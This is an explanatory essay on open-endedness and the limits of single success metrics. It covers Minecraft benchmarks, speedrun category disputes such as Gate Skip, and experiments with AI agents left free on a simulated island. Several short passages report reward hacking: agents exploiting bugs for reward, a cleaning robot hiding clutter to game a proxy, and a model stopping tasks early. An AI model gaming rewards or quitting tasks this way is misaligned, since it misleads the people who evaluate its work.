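# Open-endedness and the limits of a single goal metric: Stanley and Lehman's argument and what it means for AI agents

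## Why some environments have no single measure of success

Open-endedness is the property of a process that keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point. Biological evolution is the usual example. It began with something like a single cell, has produced trees, birds and people, and has not stopped. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that inventors, scientists and learning algorithms often reach ambitious results by searching in this way, and often miss them when they measure every step against a goal fixed in advance. Their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) presents the argument to general readers. A related argument is that in many environments, no single number captures what it means to act well. Both arguments bear on artificial intelligence (AI), because designers usually train and grade AI systems with numbers.

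Lehman studied under Stanley at the University of Central Florida, where they developed novelty search, an algorithm that rewards candidates for differing from earlier ones. They later worked together at Uber and OpenAI. According to Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), Stanley now leads the company's open-endedness team, and Lehman was among the first to join it. In the same profile, Stanley now defines open-endedness as a divergent search that keeps making interesting discoveries indefinitely, ideally more interesting ones the longer it runs. A divergent search branches out instead of closing in on one answer.

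The word "interesting" matters in that definition because, as Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) point out in *Open-endedness*, a program can generate new jittery robot paths through a maze almost forever without producing any of much value. According to *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026), Hughes and colleagues (2024) similarly want an open-ended system to aim for learnability as well as novelty. Stanley and colleagues also want new problems, not just new solutions to old ones. Trees, for example, were one solution to the problem of survival, and they made a new way of surviving possible for giraffes.

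### Agents, rewards and proxies

An agent is anything that observes a situation and acts in it, such as a chess program, a cleaning robot or a person at a keyboard. Its environment is the world, simulated or real, in which it acts and sees the results. An objective is a result, fixed in advance, that someone directs the agent towards, and a success metric is a number for how well the agent has done. A reward function is the rule that gives an agent numerical rewards for what it does during training, and training adjusts the agent to raise the total. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a home robot that earns reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if it breaks the mug.

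Chess has a single measure of success, which is winning. The rules define a win, a program can check for one, training can give a reward of +1 for it, and the same number can be used to rank the players. The result stands even if spectators find a program's games dull.

Most tasks lack such a number, so designers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. The owner of the home robot wants a clean house with everything in its place. If the designer rewards the robot for reducing visible clutter, it can do very well by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to learning algorithms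 treating a reward function as the complete definition of the best behaviour in every circumstance, including those the designer never thought of. They argue that it should be treated only as evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wants.

### Four difficulties that look alike

The video game Minecraft is a common contrast to chess. Players dig up and place blocks in a practically endless landscape, make tools, fight monsters and build whatever they like. The game has optional achievements, and defeating a powerful monster, the Ender Dragon, opens the way to the closing credits, but players can keep playing after that. Its developer, Mojang, tells new players that "there is no wrong way to play Minecraft". AI researchers have run into four separate difficulties with the game, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

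Some environments have no assigned goal. *MineDojo* (2022), which introduced a collection of thousands of Minecraft tasks, describes the game as having "no specific reward to maximize and no fixed storyline to follow". *Creative Agents* (2023) defines the environment as M = (S, A, P, ρ), where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions open to the agent, P is the rule by which an action leads from one state to the next, and ρ gives the probabilities of the starting states. A standard description of a learning problem would also include a reward function. Without one, the definition determines what can happen but not which outcomes are good, so the goal has to come from outside. In *Creative Agents* it comes as an instruction in ordinary language.

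In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed each of thirteen copies of an AI coding agent alone on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They gave each copy thirty hours and deliberately set no task, score or success condition. Eight of them climbed the island's highest point. One never set foot on a raised platform and spent most of its time laying out patterns, including a clock, a butterfly and a sailboat. Nobody can say which agent did better without first choosing a goal. The researchers later tested the agents on four measurable goals, such as building a tall tower in a fixed time. The set-up was not wholly neutral, since a file in each agent's workspace described the agent as curious and easily bored.

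In other cases people have several reasonable goals that compete. Time spent building a cathedral can't be spent trying to reach the dragon. Each goal may be measurable, but there is no fixed way to weigh one against another. A single total would also hide uneven progress. *MCU* (2023), a framework for testing Minecraft agents, reports that the best agents have improved at completing tasks and using materials but remain weak in creativity and in recognising errors.

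Collecting a diamond poses a different problem. Everyone agrees on the goal, and a program can check the player's inventory for a diamond, but a beginner almost never gets one. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, which *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) equates to 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An agent that starts by acting at random will practically never perform the right sequence, and if every attempt earns zero reward, the agent can't tell which came closest. Researchers therefore reward steps along the way. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) lists twelve, worth one point each: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and the diamond itself. With rewards of this kind, the algorithm in *Mastering Diverse Domains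 through World Models* (2023) became the first to collect diamonds from scratch without human data, and every agent in that experiment eventually found them. The points are a proxy, and an agent with eleven of them and no diamond has still failed. But nobody had to reconsider the goal, because a better learning algorithm and more frequent rewards were enough to reach it.

Shah and colleagues set competitors the task of making a waterfall in Minecraft and taking a scenic picture of it. Another task was to build a house in the style of the surrounding village without damaging the village. A program can check whether water is flowing, but a rule for "scenic" or "the same style" is much harder to write. People who watch two attempts can often pick the better one. The organisers therefore supplied no reward function. Human raters compared videos of two agents at a time, and TrueSkill, a rating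 system, turned their choices into scores. *BEDD* (2023), which describes a dataset from the competition, makes the same distinction between tasks such as diamond collection, for which programmers can write a reward, and tasks that people designed to make a reward hard to write. Shah and colleagues concede, however, that different raters will not give exactly the same verdicts, and that raters may overlook what matters or give weight to what does not.

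### An invented example with three players

Of these difficulties, conflicting goals are the hardest to resolve with more information, as this invented example shows. Three Minecraft players receive marks out of ten for speed, building and exploration. The last three columns give their totals under three sets of weights.

| Player | Speed | Building | Exploration | Equal weights | Speed doubled | Building doubled |
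|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 4 | 14 | **23** | 15 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 3 | 14 | 16 | **23** |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 | **15** | 18 | 18 |

With equal weights, C wins by one point. A wins if speed counts double, and B wins if building does. Much smaller changes can also alter the result. If speed has weight *w* and the other two categories have weight 1, A scores 9*w* + 5 and C scores 3*w* + 12, so A overtakes C once *w* passes 7/6, or about 1.17. B overtakes C at the same weight on building. Nothing in the marks or the game determines whether speed should have a weight of 1 or 1.2. Somebody also had to decide that a certain finishing time and a certain house are both worth a 9, which is another way of choosing weights.

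Some comparisons come out the same whatever positive weights are chosen. A fourth player with marks of 2, 1 and 2 would trail C in every category, so no set of positive weights could put that player ahead. People without a single metric can therefore still agree that some play is worse than other play, even though they don't have a complete ranking.

Real tests behave in much the same way. Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCraft*, had four AI systems play Minecraft from screenshots, with keyboard and mouse, while the game kept running. On eight survival tasks they recorded the share of checkpoints that each system reached and how often it died:

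| System | Mean score (0 to 100) | Deaths per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| GPT-6-astra | 11.5 | 2.9 |

GPT-6-astra has the lowest score but the fewest deaths, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a close second by score but has far more deaths than the rest. GPT-6-astra's low death count should be read with care, because it regularly stopped early when it judged that it could not finish, and an agent cannot die after it stops playing. Claude Opus 5.5 also had the highest score on a set of community-made maps and on the full game starting with no items. It would rank first under any weighting of those three scores, but if the total also includes deaths, its lead depends on the weights.

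The designers' choices matter most in borderline cases. The stated goal of the full game in *LiveCraft* is to defeat the Ender Dragon within ten hours. The game also has 76 equally weighted checkpoints. In one run, with tools that automated much of the play, Claude Opus 5.5 killed the dragon but missed three other checkpoints. It scored 96.1, and Xie and colleagues do not count the run as solved.

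Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, made the opposite choice at Google DeepMind. They told a team of four agents that defeating the dragon was "the only criterion". The agents killed it after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths, which was a complete success by that criterion. They were also faster than the human median of 45 hours to finish the main story, although they shared the work and played on Easy difficulty. But the human speedrun record for a random world is under seven minutes, and under the ten-hour limit in *LiveCraft*, the run would have ended before the agents killed the dragon.

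Benchmarks need rules of this sort, but *Endless Frontiers?*, the abstract of a talk at a 2020 ICML machine-learning workshop, warns that the features that make a good benchmark also produce brittle agents. Its example is simple arcade-style games, which have tightly defined tasks and mostly static worlds.

### The search claim and the evaluation claim

Discussions of open-endedness often combine two claims, neither of which implies the other. The search claim is that guiding a search by its objective can be a bad way to reach that objective. A search that keeps only what scores better may discard a discovery that would have led to the goal, such as a precursor to wings that does not yet increase speed. The evaluation claim is that in some environments no single metric captures correct behaviour.

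Experiments with simulated two-legged robots support the claim about search but do not test the claim about evaluation. Stanley and colleagues describe starting with a population of robots that could not walk. Conventional breeding selected the best walkers in each generation. Novelty search selected only for gaits unlike earlier ones, and the walkers it produced were on average significantly better. That comparison depends on a clear measure of walking, which worked well for evaluating the results even though selecting for it was a poor way to search.

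In the dragon run, by contrast, four agents pursued a fixed objective and reached it by a route that human players had worked out long before. There is no sign in the record that pursuing the objective took them in the wrong direction. Even so, how well they played depends on whether one measures completion, time or deaths.

Someone who accepts only the search claim can ignore the metric while searching, then use it to pick the best result. Accepting only the evaluation claim still allows optimisation, but somebody with the right to choose must first set the weights.

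Stanley and Lehman are known for the search claim, but their 2017 essay with Soros comes close to the evaluation claim when it discusses innovation. Gears on a bicycle count as an innovation only where there are hills and people who care to climb them, so they doubt that innovation can be measured independently of context, and suggest that researchers may have to stop looking for a "foolproof objective measure" of open-endedness. This concerns the products of a creative process, and applying it to an agent's conduct takes a further step. Shah and colleagues go further in that direction, arguing that in realistic settings any hard-coded reward function is likely to be at best a rough proxy for what people want. But a goal that is hard to write down may still be one goal, which a good judge could score with one number. The final score in Shah and colleagues' own competition is such a number,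 an average over four tasks after the scores on each are rescaled to the same mean and spread. The three invented players make the stronger case for the evaluation claim, since judges could know everything about how each played and still disagree about who won.

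## How speedrunning, exploit-finding and other self-set goals arise

Players of a game with no single measure of success often invent one. A self-set goal is one that a player or agent adopts without the environment or a designer assigning it. People set such goals outside games too. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) mentions Gareth Wild, who decided to park in every space of one grocery store's car park.

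Speedrunning is a well-documented example, because players publish their rules and argue about them in public. A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game, or a defined part of it, as fast as possible under rules that players have agreed on. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) reports that a charity speedrunning event in 2020 drew up to 237,523 viewers at once and raised about $3.16 million.

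### How a speedrun becomes a goal

Players usually start speedrunning a game, or trying to finish it faster, after they have finished it normally. They could instead move on to another game or replay the same one in a different way. Speedrunners often measure themselves by something the designer never rewarded. *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a 1998 Nintendo adventure game, has the same ending whether the player takes an afternoon or a month.

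"Finish faster" is still too vague for a competition. Players have to agree when the clock starts and stops. Ricksand's *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* quotes a definition from the games scholar Rainforest Scully-Blaker, in which a run lasts from the first necessary button press to the last. Players also have to agree what counts as finishing and which methods are legal. When they want different rules, they split a game into categories.

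In the "any%" category, a runner may reach the ending with any percentage of the game completed, and usually uses programming errors to get there. A "100%" run must accomplish every objective. If the game displays a completion percentage, players usually accept that figure as the measure, and otherwise they write their own list of objectives. A "glitchless" run can't use glitches, and players can combine categories, as in glitchless 100%.

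According to Groß and colleagues, players often decide these rules by poll. They publish their run results on leaderboards, which require video proof. The main leaderboard site, speedrun.com, also bans altered hardware in every game. Players distinguish runs that a person performs live from tool-assisted speedruns, in which someone scripts every button press beforehand and a program plays the script back.

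Once a category's rules are set, time is a precise metric for comparing valid runs, and ordinary optimisation becomes useful. Runners plan a route by looking for the quickest order in which to complete the events the game requires, some of which depend on others. Groß and colleagues describe a player of the racing game *TrackMania Nations Forever* who treated the checkpoints on a track as a travelling-salesperson problem, the task of finding the shortest tour through a set of points. The player used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate routes, then tested its suggestions by driving them, which led to faster times on the leaderboard.

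Precise timing does not explain why players should race in one category rather than another. In July 2014, a runner finished *Ocarina of Time* in 18 minutes and 10 seconds. *Practical Imperfections* (Stewart, 2014) reports that the hero, Link, stayed a child throughout, never picked up his first sword and beat the final enemy with a stick, thanks to a bug known as the Infinite Sword Glitch. The run would not qualify in a 100% category, because it skipped most of the game, or in a glitchless category, because it used the bug. *Ocarina of Time* had eight major categories when Ricksand wrote about it. Choosing among them is like choosing the weights for the three invented Minecraft players, because the game does not determine the choice, though the ranking is clear once the choice is made.

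### The dispute over Gate Skip

A trick called Gate Skip forced the glitchless runners of *Ocarina of Time* to decide what their category was for. According to the games site Kotaku, a glitch hunter known as Rosewater found a way past a large gate in an area Link cannot normally visit as a child. A bomb blast launches Link off a high platform, and a mid-air sword slash carries him over the gate. The trick saves four to five minutes. Players thought only a tool-assisted run could manage it until Daniel Baamonde, who held the glitchless record, did it by hand.

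The bomb and the sword each work as the designers intended, but combining them changes the run dramatically. The glitchless category grew out of a Japanese one called Bug Limit, which banned many tricks and rewarded fast, accurate movement. Makai, the runner in second place, told Kotaku that Japanese players judged a glitch by both technique and result, while Western players looked only at technique. Gate Skip was clearly legal under the Western definition but doubtful under the Japanese one.

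Runners also argued over other terms, such as "out of bounds". Those who favoured movement wanted it to mean anywhere Link was never supposed to be, while those who favoured large skips wanted it to mean only areas beyond the normal limits of the map. Baamonde suggested two sets of rules so that each group could have its own category, but the community had yet to vote when Kotaku reported the dispute.

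The leaderboard ended up using the definition by technique. Ricksand quotes its principle: "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends." TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted runs, likewise says the community voted for a definition that allows almost anything unless the player performs a glitch to achieve it. Gate Skip is allowed under that definition. According to the leaderboard's notes, a glitch is hard to define and the rules are imperfect. The notes also list permitted and banned techniques one by one.

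The runners accepted the recorded times but disagreed about whether a run with the skip belonged in the same competition as a run without it, so more accurate timing could not have settled the dispute.

Ricksand looks for a firmer basis than a vote and tries three positions from the philosophy of sport. Under formalism, the rules define the game. But if the game's code is the rulebook, nothing a player does inside the game can break the rules, and even cheat codes are legal. Interpretivism is based on the game's purpose and the skills it tests, but few games have speed as their purpose. Conventionalism, which is based on what players have agreed, describes speedrunning best. Ricksand objects that it makes the rules arbitrary, since the same run could set a record or be invalid depending only on when someone performs it.

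Ricksand therefore proposes that a glitchless run may use any technique that does not contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Groß and colleagues reply that some glitches leave no trace in that world, that audiences partly decide what is true in a fiction, and that speedrunning is arbitrary by nature. They are right that nothing about *Ocarina of Time* requires anyone to race through it. But "arbitrary" can suggest that players have no reasons for their rules, and runners in the Gate Skip dispute did have reasons. Some valued movement and others valued difficult tricks. A vote could settle which rules to use without showing that either group was mistaken about the game.

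### Perfecting a game or taking it apart

Scully-Blaker distinguishes two kinds of speedrun. In a finesse run, the player does roughly what the designer would expect of an ideal player, with extreme efficiency. In a deconstructive run, the player uses glitches to break the planned sequence of events and may skip hours of the game. In *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, Scully-Blaker links this to the difference between implicit rules, which players assume from the look of the world or from other games, and explicit rules, which the code enforces. For example, walking through a wall breaks an implicit rule but no explicit one if the code allows it.

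Many techniques fall between the two kinds of run. Link moves faster backwards than forwards in *Ocarina of Time*, so runners spend much of the game walking backwards. They also let Link die on purpose, because the game revives him at a fixed place that may be closer to the next objective. Ricksand points out that an ideal player would be unlikely to die deliberately, yet dying and reviving work as designed. Groß and colleagues accept that most runs are mixed and treat Scully-Blaker's categories as ends of a range.

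An exploit, in the broad sense, is any use of an environment's rules or bugs that its designer did not intend. Both the deliberate death and the Infinite Sword Glitch qualify. Ricksand uses the word more narrowly, for working mechanics with unintended results, and calls a malfunction a glitch. Some exploits require detailed knowledge of the software. Groß and colleagues describe one called Reverse Bottle Adventure, which relies on the numbers *Ocarina of Time* uses internally to identify items. A player can make the game add items to Link's inventory or remove them by performing very specific actions.

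Finding exploits can become a goal in its own right. Stewart credits the 18-minute run to more than 15 years of work by glitch hunters as well as runners. According to *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024), players still look for new glitches in old Mario games. They appear to work mainly by reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program operates, and they rarely use the automated bug-finding methods that professional software engineers use. Players also make tool-assisted demonstrations that, as Groß and colleagues explain, show off exotic ways of playing with little attempt to optimise the time. A glitch hunter can therefore succeed with a trick that no human can perform or that saves no time.

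*Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025) explains the appeal of glitch hunting through self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. Mastering an obscure technique meets a need for competence, and sharing it with other players meets a need for connection. Trained game agents also find exploits, often as reward hacking, where the exploit earns reward but defeats the reward's purpose. The reward function pushes agents toward these exploits, whereas glitch hunters decide for themselves that a broken game is worth studying.

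### Writing a playful goal as a program

Speedrunners write their rules in ordinary language and vote on unclear cases, whereas Davidson and colleagues wanted to represent people's invented goals exactly enough for a computer to score them. They built a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin and furniture, and asked people online to explore it and invent a single-player game. Participants described any setup, the gameplay and the scoring in their own words, and could then try the game and revise it. After removing duplicates, unclear entries and games that broke the instructions, they had 98 games.

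The researchers translated each game by hand into a program with two required parts, the conditions of play and the scoring rule. A program could also specify how to prepare the room and when the game ends. In one participant's game, the player throws a ball against a wall and scores one point for each rebound they catch or touch. The program checks for three events in order: the player holds the ball, the ball moves freely and touches a wall, and the player holds or touches it again. If someone throws six times, hits the wall five times and catches three rebounds, the score is three.

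In mathematical terms, such a program is a function *R* that takes a whole history of play and returns a number:

*R*(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …, *s*ₜ) = score

Here each *s* is a state of the room and each *a* is an action. The function needs the history because different histories can end in the same state. A player holding a ball may have caught it on the rebound or never thrown it.

The researchers checked their translations against recordings of the participants playing. In an earlier version of the study, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), 86 of the 98 participants satisfied at least one part of the program translated from their game, and 56 satisfied every part. Some of the rest may have failed at their own games, so these figures could understate how well the programs match people's intentions. But the instructions required a scoring system,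 and the researchers left out games that needed too much interpretation, so the collection cannot show how many of people's goals have a natural score.

Most of the games combined familiar elements. People threw balls and stacked blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. Five structures made up almost half of all structure occurrences in the programs, while half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once.

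Davidson and colleagues then wrote an algorithm to generate games of the same sort. It rated a game *g* by the formula *f*(*g*) = *θ* · *φ*(*g*), where *φ*(*g*) is a list of 89 measured features of the program and *θ* is a list of weights. The algorithm learned the weights by comparing the 98 human games with about 100,000 damaged versions, in which a random part of the program had changed. An evolutionary search repeatedly altered programs and kept the highest-rated one in each of 2,000 categories, defined by features such as how much throwing or stacking a game involved. The human games occupied only 47 of those categories.

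One hundred people rated a selection of games on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing where each came from. In the table, a generated game is "matched" if its category also contained a human one and "unmatched" if it did not.

| Mean rating | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
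| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between human and matched games on any of seven scales. Raters considered unmatched games less human-like, less fun and harder to understand. Games with higher values of *f* were rated more fun but less creative, probably because the formula favours games typical of the collection. The algorithm is therefore better at producing another plausible throwing game than a good game of an unfamiliar kind. Raters also agreed little with one another, and even the human games scored only about 2.5 for fun, which limits what can be concluded from the small differences.

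A similar study in Minecraft shows the limits of programs of this kind. *Novel Goal Creation and Evaluation in Open-Ended Games*, by Todd, Chu and colleagues, asked 50 people to invent goals that a player could reach within minutes and whose success could be measured objectively. "Jump from a mountain into a body of water" was easy to translate into a program. The program starts with the player in a mountain area, ends with the player on water, and requires that the player never touch the ground in between. But the researchers could translate only 100 of the 150 goals they selected for rating.

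"Build a house" was one of the failures, because Minecraft has no objective definition of a house. A larger programming vocabulary would cover some of the missing goals, but Todd and colleagues argue that any language a computer can evaluate will exclude subjective ones. Players could still vote on what counts as a house, as the *Ocarina of Time* runners voted on what counts as a glitch. A program could then apply their definition precisely, though the definition would still rest on their agreement.

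### Agents that choose their own activities

AI researchers have built agents that generate their own goals, usually with some numerical measure still guiding the process. Cloos and colleagues survey several approaches. Curiosity methods reward an agent for meeting things it predicts badly, or for getting better at predicting them. Autotelic agents invent goals, choose among them and practise achieving them. POET, which Stanley and Lehman developed with Rui Wang and Jeff Clune, generates new learning environments together with solutions to them. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, prompts a language model to propose the next task and stores the skills that work. Davidson and colleagues add that the goals in such systems are often little more than target positions or short phrases, and are much poorer than the goals people invent.

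The island experiment by Cloos and colleagues had no such guiding number. Its thirteen agents each ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 inside the coding tool Claude Code. The agents received the positions and shapes of objects only as text, and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. A supervising program opened each session with the word "Begin" and, whenever an agent stopped, prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the program cleared the conversation and restored the island, but each agent kept its notes, which included a log of events and a file of techniques and beliefs.

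Besides climbing and making pictures, the agents built towers, four of which reached ten blocks or more. One agent mounted the ring as a basketball hoop and arranged ten blocks as bowling pins. The agent that mostly laid out patterns made one in each of 25 consecutive sessions, first checking its list of earlier figures to avoid repeats. Some agents tested the island's physics, for example by comparing throws from the ground with throws in mid-jump. Some also rested, and answered the request to continue with a single full stop.

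Several agents also made up extra rules for themselves. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Another set out to place a cube on each of the island's eleven plateaus in a single session, which it called a "Grand Slam".

The closest parallel with speedrunning is an agent that cancelled its own juggling record. It had written a program to juggle two blocks, and the program counted fifty cycles without a drop. The agent then noticed that all fifty cycles had taken 2.4 seconds, although a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The program had mostly been grabbing the blocks again before they could fly away. The agent cancelled the record and tried again under stricter criteria, even though no one else had set the rule or was checking the result.

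Other models did less with the same freedom. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, using each company's own coding tool for its model. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a ground pattern. Only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire, the island's highest point. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or editing their files.

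The researchers also compared Opus 4.7 with two smaller Claude models over ten hours. A judging model, Claude Opus 5, looked for four signs of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe and goals that the agent readily changed. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, on each. The judge added up the scores of separate episodes, so an agent could score higher just by doing more.

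### What the agents learned without a task

Cloos and colleagues later tested the Opus 4.7 agents on four assigned goals, giving them one hour for each goal in a fresh copy of the island. They compared these agents with thirteen newcomers that used the same model but had empty notes.

| Assigned goal | Result compared | After 30 hours | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | Agents that built more than two | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
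| Put objects on the Spire | Mean number of objects | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | Agents that failed | 3 of 13 | More than half |
| Build the tallest single tower | Height in blocks | Similar | Similar |

The island started with enough cubes for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent had to discover that throwing the rock hard enough created new cubes. The best experienced agent built sixteen towers, while the best newcomer built six.

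Since the model was identical in both groups, any difference had to come from the notes. The researchers tested this by erasing every mention of one technique from an agent's files and running the edited and original versions five times on each goal. When they removed the rock technique from one agent, its average fell from six towers to two, and its other scores stayed the same. A second agent built significantly taller towers after they erased its false belief that blocks stack more reliably when thrown than when placed. The pattern-making agent never climbed because its notes listed as "verified" the false belief that jumping was useless for climbing.

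The third edit removed an exploit from one agent's notes. Six agents had found that a block thrown in mid-jump inherits the speed of the jump and flies much higher than one thrown from the ground. Cloos and colleagues did not know that their island allowed this. An AI coding tool had added the rule unprompted while writing the simulation. After the edit, the agent's time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But it became better at putting many objects there, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

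These edits are good evidence that written notes carried particular skills from self-chosen activities to assigned ones, although they cover only three selected agents. They are weaker evidence for the value of choosing freely, because the newcomers had no experience of the island and the study had no group that spent thirty hours practising assigned tasks. Such a group might have done even better.

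### Did the prompt and the training text supply the goals?

The agents arguably did receive goals, though indirectly. The persona file described each agent as curious and fond of exploring, and the instructions called it "a being living in your world". An agent that explores after reading this may just be following instructions.

Cloos and colleagues tested part of this objection by running five more Claude agents without the persona file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents had the full persona file and did far less. The description of a curious character was therefore neither necessary for Claude's variety nor enough to produce it in other models. With five runs in each comparison, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. They also changed the coding tool along with the model, so the models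 alone may not explain the differences between companies.

Other cues remained without the persona file. The template for the agents' notes prompted them to record techniques and hypotheses. The island's text descriptions included names such as "Peak", "Spire" and "Ring", and a name like "Spire" suggests climbing. The supervising program also mattered. In earlier trials, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers introduced the hourly restart.

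The training text is a harder problem, because no one can remove it. Basketball, bowling and the constellation Orion, which one agent laid out in cubes, come from human culture, not from an island with twelve cubes. Cloos and colleagues answer that memorised examples cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the agents acted in an unfamiliar world and learned things there that improved their later performance. This is convincing for the techniques, since no text could have told an agent how a mid-air throw works on this particular island. It is less convincing for the goals, because an agent can work out new physics to play a game it already knows from its training text.

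People borrow their goals too. Davidson's participants threw balls into bins, and the Western glitchless runners took their category from Japanese players. A borrowed goal can still be self-set if nobody assigned it, so many of the agents' goals qualify. The objection does refute the stronger claim that the designers had no influence on the goals. Developers choose the training text and the model, and experimenters choose the world and the wording of the prompt. Any of these choices can make some goals more likely than others without naming one. Repeating the experiment with neutral object names, blank note files and no request to continue would show how much the remaining cues contributed.

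## Stanley and Lehman's case against ambitious objectives

Stanley and Lehman accept that measuring progress towards a goal works when the goal is within easy reach, as when speedrunners try to get faster. For more ambitious goals, such as curing cancer, they argue that measuring progress often leads people away from the discoveries they need to make first. They came to this view through experiments with evolved pictures and simulated robots, and their 2015 book applies it to schools, science and society.

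### The argument in four steps

1. An ambitious result depends on stepping stones, which are intermediate discoveries that make later ones possible.
2. Stepping stones often do not resemble the result they lead to.
3. A measure of closeness to the result therefore gives low scores to some of the right steps and high scores to some of the wrong ones.
4. Following the measure can therefore prevent the result.

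Stanley and Lehman illustrate the second premise with the vacuum tube, a device that channels an electric current through a vacuum. In FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a collection of extracts from the book, they point out that the first computer used vacuum tubes, although the history of the tubes had nothing to do with computers. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130*, Stanley imagines gathering the cleverest people of 5,000 years ago and telling them to build a computer. They would have failed because they had no electricity and no reason to look for it, and they would have dropped other work that might have led to something useful. Yet over the next 5,000 years, people did invent the computer without anyone planning all the steps.

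Rutt, the programme's host, objected that there were other routes. Vannevar Bush built analogue computers from gears and axles, and engineers can build digital ones from electromechanical relays. Stanley replied that nearly every route through a complex space is surprising at some point. That is plausible, but if there are many routes, a planner can miss one stepping stone and still reach the goal by another route.

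The people who took the last few steps did have an objective. Rutt noted that by about 1940 the computer was only two or three steps away, and that the war gave engineers a reason to take them. The Wright brothers also intended to fly, and they used a kind of engine that others had invented for other purposes. These examples support the claim that early stepping stones often come from unrelated work, but they don't show that the people who combined them should have worked without a goal.

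The third premise describes what search researchers call deception, where steps that raise the score lead away from the solution. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers outwards tightens the trap, and you have to push them inwards to get free. Similarly, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for distance may learn to fall as far forward as possible, which doesn't lead to walking.

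How common deception is depends partly on its definition. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidate solutions, will not solve it in a reasonable time by following the objective. Problems too hard for this kind of search are then deceptive by definition, so calling them deceptive explains little. A score can also fail to guide a search without misleading it, as when every early attempt at Minecraft's diamond task earns zero.

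Stanley and Lehman exempt modest objectives, which they describe as one stepping stone away. Stanley's examples are making lunch and upgrading a company's software. This exemption keeps the argument from becoming absurd but is hard to apply in advance. The book compares a search to crossing a misty lake on stepping stones when only the nearest are visible. Someone who can't see the far shore can't tell how many stones remain, and so may not know whether the exemption applies.

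### Picbreeder and the Skull

Stanley's doubts about objectives began with Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a small set, and the program produced a new set of altered versions. They could publish the results, and anyone could continue breeding from a published picture. A small network of mathematical functions generated each picture by taking the position of a point and returning its shade. Mutations could add functions and connections to the network, so the pictures could become more elaborate.

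Visitors bred pictures that looked like cars, butterflies, apples and a skull. The skull's ancestors included pictures that resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors had picked these pictures because they liked them, not because they were looking for a skull. According to Stanley, nearly every interesting picture on the site had a similar history, and visitors who came with a particular picture in mind usually failed to produce it.

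Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this with six published pictures as targets. They kept Picbreeder's software but replaced the visitors with a formula that scored each picture by how closely its shades and the changes between neighbouring points matched the target's. Each generation had 150 pictures, compared with 15 on Picbreeder, and a run could last 30,000 generations.

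| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Mean generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The successful copies were also more complex than the original Crescent. Their networks averaged about 26 connections, while the original used 7. Woolley and Stanley explain that the formula rewarded small repairs to separate parts of the picture, each of which added a little more structure to the network.

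Woolley and Stanley defend the formula, arguing that a stricter comparison would have made things worse because the first seven or so ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and would have scored even lower. They also checked the formula on an easier version of the task. When they supplied the right network structure for the Simple picture and left only the connection strengths to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

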